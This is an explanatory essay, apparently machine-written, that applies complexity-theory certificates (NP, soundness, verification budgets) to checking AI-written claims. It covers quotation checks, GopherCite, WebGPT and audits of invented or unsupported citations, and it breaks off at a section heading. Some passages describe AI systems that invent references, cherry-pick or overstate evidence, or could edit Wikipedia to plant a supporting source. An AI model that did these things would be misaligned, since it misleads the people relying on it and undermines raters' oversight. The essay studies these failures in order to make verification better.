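# Evidence as a certificate that a limited verifier can check

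## Claims, certificates and the cost of checking

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, a certificate is evidence that makes an answer easy to confirm, even if the answer was hard to find. The idea dates from the early 1970s. It is now also useful for checking the work of AI models, which write contracts, proofs and programs for people who lack the time, and often the knowledge, to redo it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes as supervising a model reliably even when the task or the model exceeds a human judge's capabilities. One response is to ask the model for evidence that a person can check in the time available.

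Writing 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers shows the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Somebody working by brute force divides by each prime in turn and succeeds at the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97 and confirming that the result is 8051. The finder could use a shortcut, since 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But the checker doesn't need to know whether the factors came from a shortcut, a long search or a lucky guess.

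The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens fast as the numbers grow. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", the name of a 260-digit challenge number that nobody had publicly factored. According to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Lu said almost nothing about his method beyond a dubious remark about paper and pencil. Anyone could still check the claim by doing the division and seeing that it left no remainder. Sixteen days later, Weis factored a larger challenge number, of 270 digits, with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors of 135 digits each. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of work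 on a single graphics chip. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in far less than a second.

### The definition of NP

In complexity theory, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Here the prover will usually be an AI model. The verifier does not trust the prover and has less time, knowledge or computing power. The verification budget is the most the verifier can use on one decision, measured in minutes, computing steps, sources opened or questions asked. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for checking outsourced computation, states that the check should take much less effort than the computation, which is what makes the arrangement worthwhile.

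The class NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") collects the yes-or-no questions that allow this. Let L be the set of inputs for which the right answer is yes. Then L is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure V such that

x ∈ L exactly when some w with |w| ≤ q(|x|) makes V(x, w) accept.

Here |x| is the length of the input, q is a polynomial such as n², and V's running time is also bounded by a polynomial in |x|. V accepts some short piece of evidence when the answer is yes, and none when the answer is no. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, call w the certificate, while Goldwasser, in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, calls it a witness. For factoring, x can be a pair of numbers such as (8051, 90), and the question is whether the first has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than the second.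 The certificate is 83. V checks that 83 lies in the range and that it divides 8051. The range check is needed because 1 divides every number.

The phrase "exactly when" combines two conditions. Completeness means that every true claim of the kind in question has evidence that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that no evidence, however chosen, makes the verifier accept a false claim. A verifier can easily be complete without being sound. Suppose it multiplies only the last three digits of each of Weis's factors, 919 and 489. The product is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391, so the verifier accepts. True factors always pass this test, but so do endless false ones, because a cheat can choose almost any two numbers ending in 919 and 489. The test would catch most slips of the pen but never a liar who knew about it.

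Completeness guarantees that good evidence exists for a true claim, but not that a particular prover can find it. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark in which every claim is true and the model has to convince a formal verifier of it within limits on time and tools. On the 36 tasks that required a single certificate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 25 over three runs. A failed attempt is therefore rather weak evidence that the claim is false.

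In NP, soundness is absolute. A verifier that tosses coins, for instance to pick an unpredictable question in an interactive proof, where verifier and prover exchange messages, may sometimes accept a false claim by chance. The soundness error, ε, is an upper bound on the probability that any prover can get a false claim accepted. In the definition that Shu and colleagues use, ε is at most 1/3. Goldwasser describes the standard way to reduce this error, which is to run the check many times with fresh randomness and accept only if every run accepts. If true claims always pass, ten runs reduce an error of 1/3 to one in 59,049.

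All of this would lose much of its point if finding were never really harder than checking. For NP as a whole, that is the question of P versus NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve, and not merely check, in polynomial time. The question was still open in December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that the two classes differ at 96 percent, after AI-generated proofs had settled an algebraic relative of the problem. But a proof either way would not settle much for someone with limited resources, because what matters to them is the gap between a particular prover's resources and a particular verifier's. Lance Fortnow points out, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing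 solvers cope with the problems people care about.

### Certificates for ordinary claims

Polynomials are not much help to someone with ten minutes. They limit how the cost of checking grows as inputs get longer, and a check that takes a year can satisfy them. For ordinary evidence it makes more sense to fix the budget outright. Let c be a claim, e the evidence that comes with it, V a checking procedure that never costs more than B, and δ a small probability. Then the two promises become:

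- If c is true, there is some e for which V(c, e) accepts.
- If c is false, then for every e that the prover might choose, the chance that V(c, e) accepts is at most δ.

If V accepts evidence under these conditions, that evidence is a certificate for c at budget B, with soundness error δ. Persuasive evidence raises the chance that the verifier accepts without limiting how often it accepts false claims. Whether something is a certificate depends on the checker as well as the evidence. A tax calculation may be a certificate for an accountant who has an hour to check it, but only persuasive for her client who has five minutes.

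The probability δ applies to a single false claim and is taken over the verifier's own random choices, such as which page to open. It is not the share of accepted claims that are false, which also depends on how many of the prover's claims are false. Suppose δ is 5 percent and every true claim passes. If half of the incoming claims are false, fewer than one in twenty of the accepted ones will be false. If 95 percent of the incoming claims are false, nearly half of the accepted ones can be false.

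Suppose a tenant asks an AI model about her forty-page lease, and the model claims that the landlord may raise the rent only once a year. She has two minutes to check this. The model could explain that leases of this type usually restrict rent reviews, that the wording of this one follows the usual pattern, and that a court would very likely read it that way. Or it could quote clause 9.2 on page 14: "The Landlord may increase the Rent no more than once in any calendar year."

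The tenant can't check the explanation in two minutes, though it may well be correct and the model may nearly always be right about leases. The model could have written the same paragraph, just as confidently, for a lease that allowed monthly increases. With the reference, she can turn to page 14 and reject the claim if the sentence isn't there, however well the model writes. If it is there, she has confirmed only that the lease contains it. Clause 31 might cancel it, so the reference certifies that the lease doesn't allow monthly increases only if she can rely on nothing else in the lease overriding the sentence.

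The expert tone is still some evidence. People who know a subject tend to sound as if they know it, so a listener who relies on tone will do better than chance in many settings. But the correlation holds only while the speaker isn't choosing the tone for its effect. The definition of soundness makes no assumption about how the prover chose e, so it covers every possible e.

### When the answer is no

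The tenant next asks whether anything in the lease lets the landlord enter without notice. If the answer is yes, the model can cite the clause number, and she can check the answer by reading that clause. But a model that truthfully answers "no" has no such clause to cite, so it seems she would have to read all forty pages to check.

Complexity theory has a formal version of this asymmetry. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates, and a question in NP need not belong to it. In Fortnow's example of a hard search, an employee of Meta must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. A list of 300 names would certify that such a group exists, because a computer can quickly check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. Nobody knows a general way to give short evidence that no such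 group exists.

Most theorists expect that no proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, which is the conjecture that NP and coNP differ. *Proof Theory* (2017) gives an equivalent statement: no proof system for propositional formulas has efficient proofs of every tautology, meaning every formula that is true however one sets its variables. The conjecture is at least as hard to prove as P ≠ NP because, as *Simple Hard Instances for Low-Depth Algebraic Proofs* (2022) notes, a proof of it would also separate P from NP.

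Some negative claims do have certificates, however. The pair 83 and 97 also certifies that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82, once the verifier has confirmed that both are prime, which takes four small divisions for each. A number has only one factorization into primes, which rules out any factor in that range. This certificate relies on a theorem about whole numbers, and there is no such theorem about leases.

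### Ratings as training material

A checker's time budget matters beyond the single user, because developers train language models on human verdicts. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer fits a second model, called the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. This method needs so many ratings that a rater can spend only minutes on each. At five minutes each, 50,000 comparisons take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At an hour each, they take twenty-five years. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a model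 that learns to draft long legal contracts. A person would have to read a whole contract carefully to produce one training label, which they consider unreasonably expensive.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares training on human ratings to NP, in that the model may find solutions the rater could not, so long as the rater can tell a good solution from a bad one. If the rater can't, training still rewards whatever the rater accepted. If a fluent explanation earns the same rating as a page reference and is easier to produce, training will favor fluent explanations, including those of false claims, even if nobody intends to deceive. Training in effect searches the possible evidence for the kind that raters accept, so the clause "for every e that the prover might choose" is a reasonable precaution. Researchers have since run experiments on how far raters can be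 misled.

### Where the analogy strains

Irving and his co-authors add that their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and the comparison does fail in places. In the definition of NP, V is an algorithm that always returns the same verdict on the same input. A human checker gets tired, skips a line, or misreads "may" as "must". If raters misjudge two quotations in a hundred, the designer of the procedure won't get δ below that level by taking more care. Repeating the check also helps less than it does with coin tosses, because repetition depends on independent errors, and two raters with the same misconception about leases will make the same mistake. Worse, the evidence can affect the checker's judgment, since the tenant has already read a confident sentence citing page 14 by the time she turns to it.

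Chen and colleagues trace the formal difficulty to what the verifier is checking. Classical results on interactive proofs apply to computations with a precise mathematical description, but a task that depends on human judgement contains what theorists call an oracle, a source of answers that one can consult but not inspect. Chen and colleagues recover some of the classical guarantees under extra conditions, one of which is that a few wrong answers from the oracle do not change the conclusion.

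A claim must also be precise before evidence can certify it. Whether 8051 has a factor below 90 has a definite answer, but whether "this drug is safe" does not until somebody fixes the dose, the patients and the acceptable risk. Even in computing, as Woodcock and colleagues explain, verifying that a machine carried out a specified computation is separate from verifying that the specification was right. Ordinary language leaves part of the specification unstated. Clause 9.2 of the imaginary lease refers to a calendar year, so the landlord could raise the rent in December and again in January without breaking it. The tenant probably took "only once a year" to mean once in any twelve months, which the sentence on page 14 does not certify.

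## How a quotation certifies a claim, check by check

The tenant could check the claim about her rent because the model gave her a sentence and the page to find it on. A verbatim quotation with a reference is the commonest certificate in ordinary language, and AI models now attach quotations or links to much of what they write. Five things have to hold before a quotation certifies a claim:

1. Existence: the reference leads to a real source.
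2. Wording: the source contains the quoted words.
3. Support: the passage, read in context, is enough to establish the claim.
4. Reliability: the source is right about the matter.
5. Representativeness: the wider evidence doesn't overturn the passage.

The existence and wording checks certify only that a document contains a particular sentence. The support check shows that the sentence, if true, supports the claim. The reliability and representativeness checks give grounds for assuming that it is true. A reader who skips those last two checks adds the source's accuracy and the prover's choice of passage to her trusted base, which is everything she relies on without checking. The risk is modest with a lease, because a lease sets its own terms and so can't be wrong about them, and because the rest of the evidence is only thirty-nine pages long. When the claim is about a drug, skipping these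 checks may account for most of the risk.

A computer can usually check existence and wording in seconds. A person needs minutes to check support, and checking representativeness can take as long as researching the question from scratch.

### Existence and wording

A program checks a web address by requesting the page. If the page doesn't load, the model may have invented the address, or the page may have disappeared since. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes these cases by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages. It counts an address as invented if the archive has no copy. When ten commercial systems were tested on research questions, between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses were dead and between 3 and 13 percent were apparently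 invented, depending on the system.

Most of these errors are easy to prevent. Rao and his co-authors wrote an 83-line checking tool and let three models call it while answering 435 questions. Dead web addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent of GPT-5.1's citations, and the other two models also ended below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool and then proposed the rejected addresses again. The tool also left 10 to 20 percent of addresses unclassified, largely because paywalls and bot-blocking stopped it from reaching them.

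Existence checks sometimes reject real references. This is a failure of completeness, because the verifier rejects good evidence. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) points out that a poorly indexed paper can get the same score as an invented one. In *OpenBioRQ*, a test of AI agents on open biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) at first counted a database's temporary refusals as missing records, which inflated the number of invented references more than tenfold. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK* (2026).

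Few people run even this simple check. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Invented references have reached print. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites estimates for 2025 that range from 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. Counts for the same venue can differ widely. *HALLMARK* describes an audit that found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or about 1 percent. *Instrument Effects* cites another audit, which cost a few cents per paper and found that roughly one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and a security conference had at least two references that were probably invented.

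If the checker can get the full text, it can check the wording with a text search. The search has to ignore differences in capitals and line breaks, but it shouldn't be much more lenient. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, had a language model pick out evidence from a paper and then matched its output to the paper's own sentences. They looked first for an identical sentence, then for a match in which one sentence contained the other, and finally for a sentence with enough words in common. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the model's sentences failed all three steps. Word overlap is fine for repairing a cooperative model's small slips, but it would be far too weak against a deceptive prover, because deleting "not" from a long sentence leaves nearly every word in place.

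### GopherCite and WebGPT

A developer can also build the wording check into the model's output, so that the model rarely misquotes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) does this with GopherCite, which is based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads pages from the results and writes an answer that puts the claim in angle brackets, the document's title in round brackets and the quotation in square brackets, with percent signs marking the boundaries.

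A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. While GopherCite writes a quotation, a small program blocks any token that would depart from the text of the retrieved documents, so the model can choose any passage but can't change its words. It can still quote separate fragments, as a writer does with an ellipsis. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted word for word about 75 percent of the time after a short round of training.

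Because the wording was settled by machine, human raters could concentrate on the content. They judged whether each response was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", with no extra information. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page to that effect. The raters marked this answer supported but not plausible.

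Raters and the reward model judged support from only the quotation and the document's title. Menick and colleagues deliberately withheld the rest of the document from the reward model so that it would have the same information as users. A quotation could therefore pass even if the next paragraph of the document retracted it. Raters were also asked whether the evidence convinced them, a test that evidence can meet by being persuasive.

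On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80 percent of the answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported. On 121 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, which call for longer explanations, they judged 67 percent plausible and supported. The samples are small, and the 90 percent confidence intervals extend six or seven points either way. Human-written answers to the factual questions, paired with evidence that people had picked, scored 83.5 percent. GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it declined about 30 percent of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90 percent for the factual questions and above 80 percent for the Reddit questions.

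None of these figures measures soundness error, which is how often raters accept a false claim. A test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, comes closer. Raters found 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but when raters compared the same answers with a key, only 22.4 percent were true. So at least 36.9 percent of all the answers were judged plausible and supported but were false, which is more than six in ten of those that raters accepted. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted an article that mentions the slogan. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true but marked them supported anyway, so clearer instructions might have narrowed the gap.

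Menick and colleagues also identify a problem that clearer instructions wouldn't solve. If no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a system that must quote evidence has nothing to quote for the true answer. In the previous section's terms, quotation is incomplete here as well as unsound. Training then favors the false answer because it comes with a quotation.

OpenAI built a similar system, WebGPT, on GPT-3 at about the same time. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a model that could search repeatedly, follow links and collect several passages. The software recorded a quotation only if it found the words on the current page. Raters judged how trustworthy each source was and whether it supported the claims, but their instructions did not require independent research. Two raters agreed 73 percent of the time. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes,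 so the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours. On TruthfulQA, 75 percent of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54 percent were both true and informative. These results cannot safely be compared directly with GopherCite's because the procedures differed. Nakano and colleagues attribute part of WebGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 to the emphasis on reliable sources.

### Does the passage support the claim?

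He and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a real source can fail to support a claim. The source may be unrelated, or it may be on the right topic but not address the point. The claim may misreport what the source states, or contradict it. The source may also support only a weaker or narrower claim, which He and colleagues count as a minor error. Three specialists applied this scheme to 1,444 citations in information science papers. Their agreement was about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even experts with detailed guidelines disagree on some cases. The evidence they selected averaged 7.27 sentences per claim, some redundant, so a single quoted sentence will often be only part of what a checker needs.

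Human authors make these errors too. He et al. mention a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter was about hospital patients. Checking that the letter existed would not have caught the error, because it did appear in a leading journal.

Three audits from 2026 measured how well sources support text written by AI models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues compared sentences in research reports with the web pages they cited. Jeong compared biomedical claims with the papers that the models gave as sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues counted how many of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The audits measure different things, so it makes no sense to average their results.

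| Audit | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 research questions | A language model, calibrated on 50–100 judgments that people reviewed | For the leading commercial models, the source backed the stated facts in 39–77% of cases |
| Jeong | 3 open-weight models, about 4,700 citations of real sources | GLM-5.1 and, separately, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly from titles and abstracts | 15.9% (GLM) or 10.6% (Claude) did not support the claim |
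| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source research systems, 20 questions | GPT-5 mini; on a related task its labels matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences | 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of sentences needing a citation had adequate support |

In Jeong's audit, only 0.7 percent of 4,863 references failed to lead to a real record, so a reader who tested the links would have found almost nothing wrong. But one model wrote that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91 percent effective and gave the database number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Although the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, a reader who looked up the database number could not have confirmed the figure. *BizSage* (2026) reports a cruder version of this fault in the research agent InternAgent-1.5, where about 40 percent of the valid citations came from unrelated fields, though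 this figure comes from the developers of a competing system.

The rates depend heavily on how strict the judge is. Jeong's main judge found full support for only 37 percent of the real citations and partial support for another 47 percent, and it's debatable whether partial support should count as support. A preliminary check by people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did. Onweller and colleagues' method probably makes the results look worse than they are. It counts uncertain judgments as failures, and it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong to only some of them.

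Even so, their comparisons of the same model under different conditions are hard to dismiss. They let GPT-5.4 make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, before writing. The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 percent with 2 calls to 17 percent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 percent. More than 92 percent of links still worked and more than 92 percent of pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

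Hirsch and colleagues looked for where support gets lost. In research systems of this kind, some AI agents search, others take notes, and one assembles the report from the material they pass along. In Nvidia's AI-Q, excerpts from a single document were faulty only 3.8 percent of the time, usually because they had lost necessary context. Notes that combined several documents had errors in 70.8 percent of sentences. When the team gave the assembling agent excerpts instead of notes, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on a set of 50 questions. The standard errors were about four points, so some of that gain may be chance, but the quality of the reports did not fall.

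Checking support by hand is slow. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students $35 an hour to check sentences against their sources, and each sentence took about ten minutes and cost nearly $6. One agent in Rao and colleagues' study supplied 113 addresses per question. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about nineteen hours, so a reader can check only a sample.

Another model can do much of this work, at least when the errors are clear. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check papers. To test the auditing agents, its developers redirected citations to the wrong papers and widened claims beyond their evidence. The agents caught every planted error in three repetitions, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. Planted errors are probably easier to recognize than the partial support that Jeong's judges disagreed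 about. Relying on such an auditor also adds it to the trusted base.

### When the source is wrong or selective

A source's reliability depends on facts outside the quoted passage. Checking who published the source and when takes a reader a minute, while examining its methods can take an expert days. GopherCite did neither and used whatever Google returned. Menick and colleagues considered a list of approved sources but decided it would not fully solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. WebGPT's raters did score sources for trustworthiness, yet one of the model's answers on TruthfulQA still claimed, based on a dubious web page, that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

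A prover might also create the source. Nakano and colleagues note that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to make a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links. If an agent can post and edit pages, the verifier would ideally check its claims against a copy of the source that predates the task.

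A quotation can pass every check so far and still mislead, because the prover chose it. GopherCite's output constraint stops the model from making up a quotation, but the web contains real sentences that support almost any claim. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues believe their own method encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing.

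To test for this, the verifier has to look for evidence that the prover left out. If she finds a failed replication in ten minutes, she can reject the claim, but if she finds nothing, she doesn't know whether to keep looking. The tenant's question about entry without notice required the same kind of search, but she had only forty pages to read. Both teams suggest giving the search to an opposing model that has an incentive to find contrary evidence.

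Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured a limited version of the problem. They call a claim smoothed if some of the cited evidence supports it but the claim is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. In one example, a report said that a method "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty of training a model on dissimilar data from different institutions. The cited papers showed that the method eases the difficulty and that performance still drops as the data become more dissimilar.

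For each main conclusion in a report, one language model searches the cited documents for passages that support it, and another searches for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for fundamentally misleading. The evaluation covered seven systems and four sets of questions. On the largest set, with at least 404 claims per system, 27 percent of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

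Some of these verdicts are doubtful. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and one of them confirmed only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or above. But the two gave identical scores only 58 percent of the time, about as often as the judge matched one of them, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as overstatement rather than fair summary. The procedure also searches only the documents that a report cites, so the score doesn't change if the model found a contrary study and left it out.

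The most likely cause is that the agents had hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from search previews, whose median length of 585 characters left little room for qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect.

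### One quotation through all five checks

Suppose a librarian asks an AI model how often such systems make up their references. The model answers that "AI research tools invent 13 percent of the web addresses they cite" and quotes a real sentence from Rao and colleagues: "We find that 3–13% of citation URLs are hallucinated".

She searches for the title and finds the paper within seconds, which confirms that it exists. The quoted sentence is in the abstract, which confirms the wording. Her search for the sentence may fail if she types a hyphen between 3 and 13, because the paper has a slightly longer dash there. An automated checker has to treat such characters as equal, or it will reject a genuine quotation.

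The claim's first problem is with support. The quotation gives a range, but the model reported its upper end as if it applied to all such tools. In the paper's results, only the deep research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 13.3 percent. The other nine systems range from 3.0 to 8.8 percent. The pooled rate for all ten is about 8.7 percent, and the Gemini agent supplied nearly half of the addresses. Under He and colleagues' scheme, the claim is partially supported. She needs perhaps ten minutes to see this and has to read well past the quoted sentence.

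The source looks reliable, since the authors work at the University of Pennsylvania, explain their method and have released their data. However, a slower reading turns up two problems. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses for ten models on these questions, but the individual models' counts add up to only 23,269. The authors also describe their rates as lower bounds, although a real page that the archive never stored would count as invented and raise the rate. Neither problem obviously explains why one agent did so much worse than the rest, but both are reasons not to rely on the exact figure.

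To find out whether 13 percent is typical, she has to read other studies. Jeong found that 0.7 percent of biomedical references led nowhere, and contrasted this with a study of mathematical writing in which about 54 percent were invented. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at least 94 percent of the links from each leading commercial model worked. These studies cover different models and fields, and a database number is different from a web address. Reconciling them could easily take an afternoon, and she would probably conclude that no single percentage describes "AI research tools".

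With only ten minutes, she could still certify the narrower claim that Rao and colleagues reported that one of the ten systems they tested invented about 13 percent of its addresses, and the others between 3 and 9 percent. She can confirm this from the paper alone because the claim is only about the paper's contents. She still wouldn't know whether the result is right or whether it holds for the system she is using.

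## Which claims in ordinary language have short certificates

In ten minutes, the librarian could certify only a claim about what one paper reported. Such a claim is true if the paper contains a particular sentence, so she only had to find that sentence. No single sentence could settle her original question, which was about AI research tools in general. Much of the difference comes from logical form, since some claims are true if they hold in one case, while others must hold in every case.

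A verifier can check the claim "8051 has a factor other than 1 and itself" with a single example, such as 83. She can check "every trial of this drug enrolled only adults" only if she has all the trials and knows that none is missing.

The table sorts claims that might appear in an AI-written report on an imaginary blood-pressure drug.

| Kind of claim | Example | Certificate | Length | What the verifier still trusts |
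|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "A trial reported lower blood pressure on the drug." | The passage that reports it | One passage | That the document is genuine |
| Conjunction | "The trial was randomized and lasted a year." | A passage for each part | Grows with the number of parts | The source for each part |
| Comparison | "The drug costs less than its main rival." | Two prices for equivalent doses | Two passages | Both price lists |
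| Superlative | "It is the cheapest approved drug of its type." | A price for every approved drug of the type | One line per rival | That the list of rivals is complete |
| General claim or denial | "No registered trial of the drug enrolled children." | Every entry in the register, or a fact that rules out exceptions | One line to a whole register | That the register is complete |
| Causal claim | "The drug lowers blood pressure." | A randomized trial with its protocol and data | At least one full paper | That the researchers ran the trial as they described, and that its patients resemble others |
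| Summary of a literature | "Most trials found a benefit." | The search method, the list of trials and each result | Often dozens of papers | The databases and the rules for including trials |
| Vague or evaluative claim | "The drug is a good option for older people." | None until somebody fixes the meaning | Depends on the meaning | That the reader would accept that meaning |

A superlative compares one thing with every rival, although the evidence for it often looks short. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large dataset of claims with marked evidence, gives the example "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Two Wikipedia sentences are enough to verify it. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other calls that county the most populous in the country. A verifier who didn't want to trust Wikipedia's ranking would need population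 figures for more than 3,000 counties. The certificate is two sentences long only because somebody else has already compared the counties, and the verifier now has to include that work in her trusted base. Refuting a superlative can take much less evidence. To reject "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", she only has to learn that Kauai is in Hawaii.

Causal claims are hard to check because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If patients who take a drug do better, the reason may be that they are younger, richer or more careful about their diet, and a verifier can't rule out every such explanation one at a time. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug. Confirming that the assignment was random replaces many separate checks with one, much as a mathematical certificate does, though there is still a calculable risk that the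 groups differed by luck. But a reader can rarely confirm the random assignment, and the result may not apply to patients unlike those in the trial.

A summary of a literature combines several of these difficulties. Checking "most trials found a benefit" requires a complete list of trials, a reading of each and a rule for what counts as a benefit. Singha Roy and colleagues observed that AI research agents overstate their evidence more when a question asks for an overview of a topic or a choice between two approaches. A question about which approach is more promising assumes that one is, and the agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. They based this observation on reading examples and did not test it by asking the same question in different ways.

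A vague claim like "this drug is safe" needs a definite meaning before it can have a certificate. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, lists what the wording has to settle: the quantifier (all, most or some), the time interval, the population, the measure and the revision of the data. "Unemployment is falling" leaves nearly all of this open. "The first official estimate of the adult unemployment rate was lower for September than for August" is a comparison whose certificate is two numbers. But a prover who chooses the meaning can pick the month and measure that make the claim true, so it's safer for the verifier to settle these before she sees the numbers.

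Evaluative words may never get an agreed meaning. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) mentions the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. A dataset had labeled the claim false and an AI fact-checker judged it true, but on re-examination Huang and colleagues classed it as unverifiable. A medal table would certify how many medals China won, but not that the number is remarkable.

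### How much evidence claims need in practice

FEVER gives an idea of how often a single sentence is enough to verify a claim. It contains 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then altered, for example by negating them or replacing a name. Other annotators decided whether the introductions of Wikipedia pages supported or refuted each claim, and marked the sentences they relied on. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

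The annotators had to combine several sentences in 16.82 percent of cases, and the evidence came from several pages in 12.15 percent. About 26 percent of the claims had insufficient evidence to support or refute them. Among the claims that had enough evidence, one sentence was enough for about 77 or 83 percent, depending on whether the first two percentages include the claims that didn't.

Many claims also had more than one possible certificate. Annotators accepted more than one sentence as appropriate evidence for 31.75 percent of claims, well above the share that needed several sentences together. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator without a suggested time limit added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. Having several certificates makes the prover's task easier, because the prover can use any one of them.

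Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found that people had annotated 91.2 percent of them correctly. Most of the faulty annotations had the right verdict but not enough evidence for it, so checking only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

FEVER probably overstates how often ordinary claims have short certificates. Its writers had to state a single fact, and most of what they wrote about was already in a Wikipedia introduction. The claims average only 9.4 words, counting punctuation marks. The annotators also excluded 6.63 percent of the claims as too vague or ambiguous. One was "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which gives no date or place. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, cites a finding that 87 percent of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page. It contrasts this with real misinformation, which may draw on several articles.

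Huang and colleagues found that claims in AI research reports of 2026 "rarely have a single verbatim supporting span", and that a difficult one can take hours to verify. Their definition of "supported" also requires that no equally credible source contradict any part of the sentence. The verdict therefore depends on whether the evidence is representative, so even a claim that rests on one passage takes a lot of work to certify.

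### Denials with short certificates

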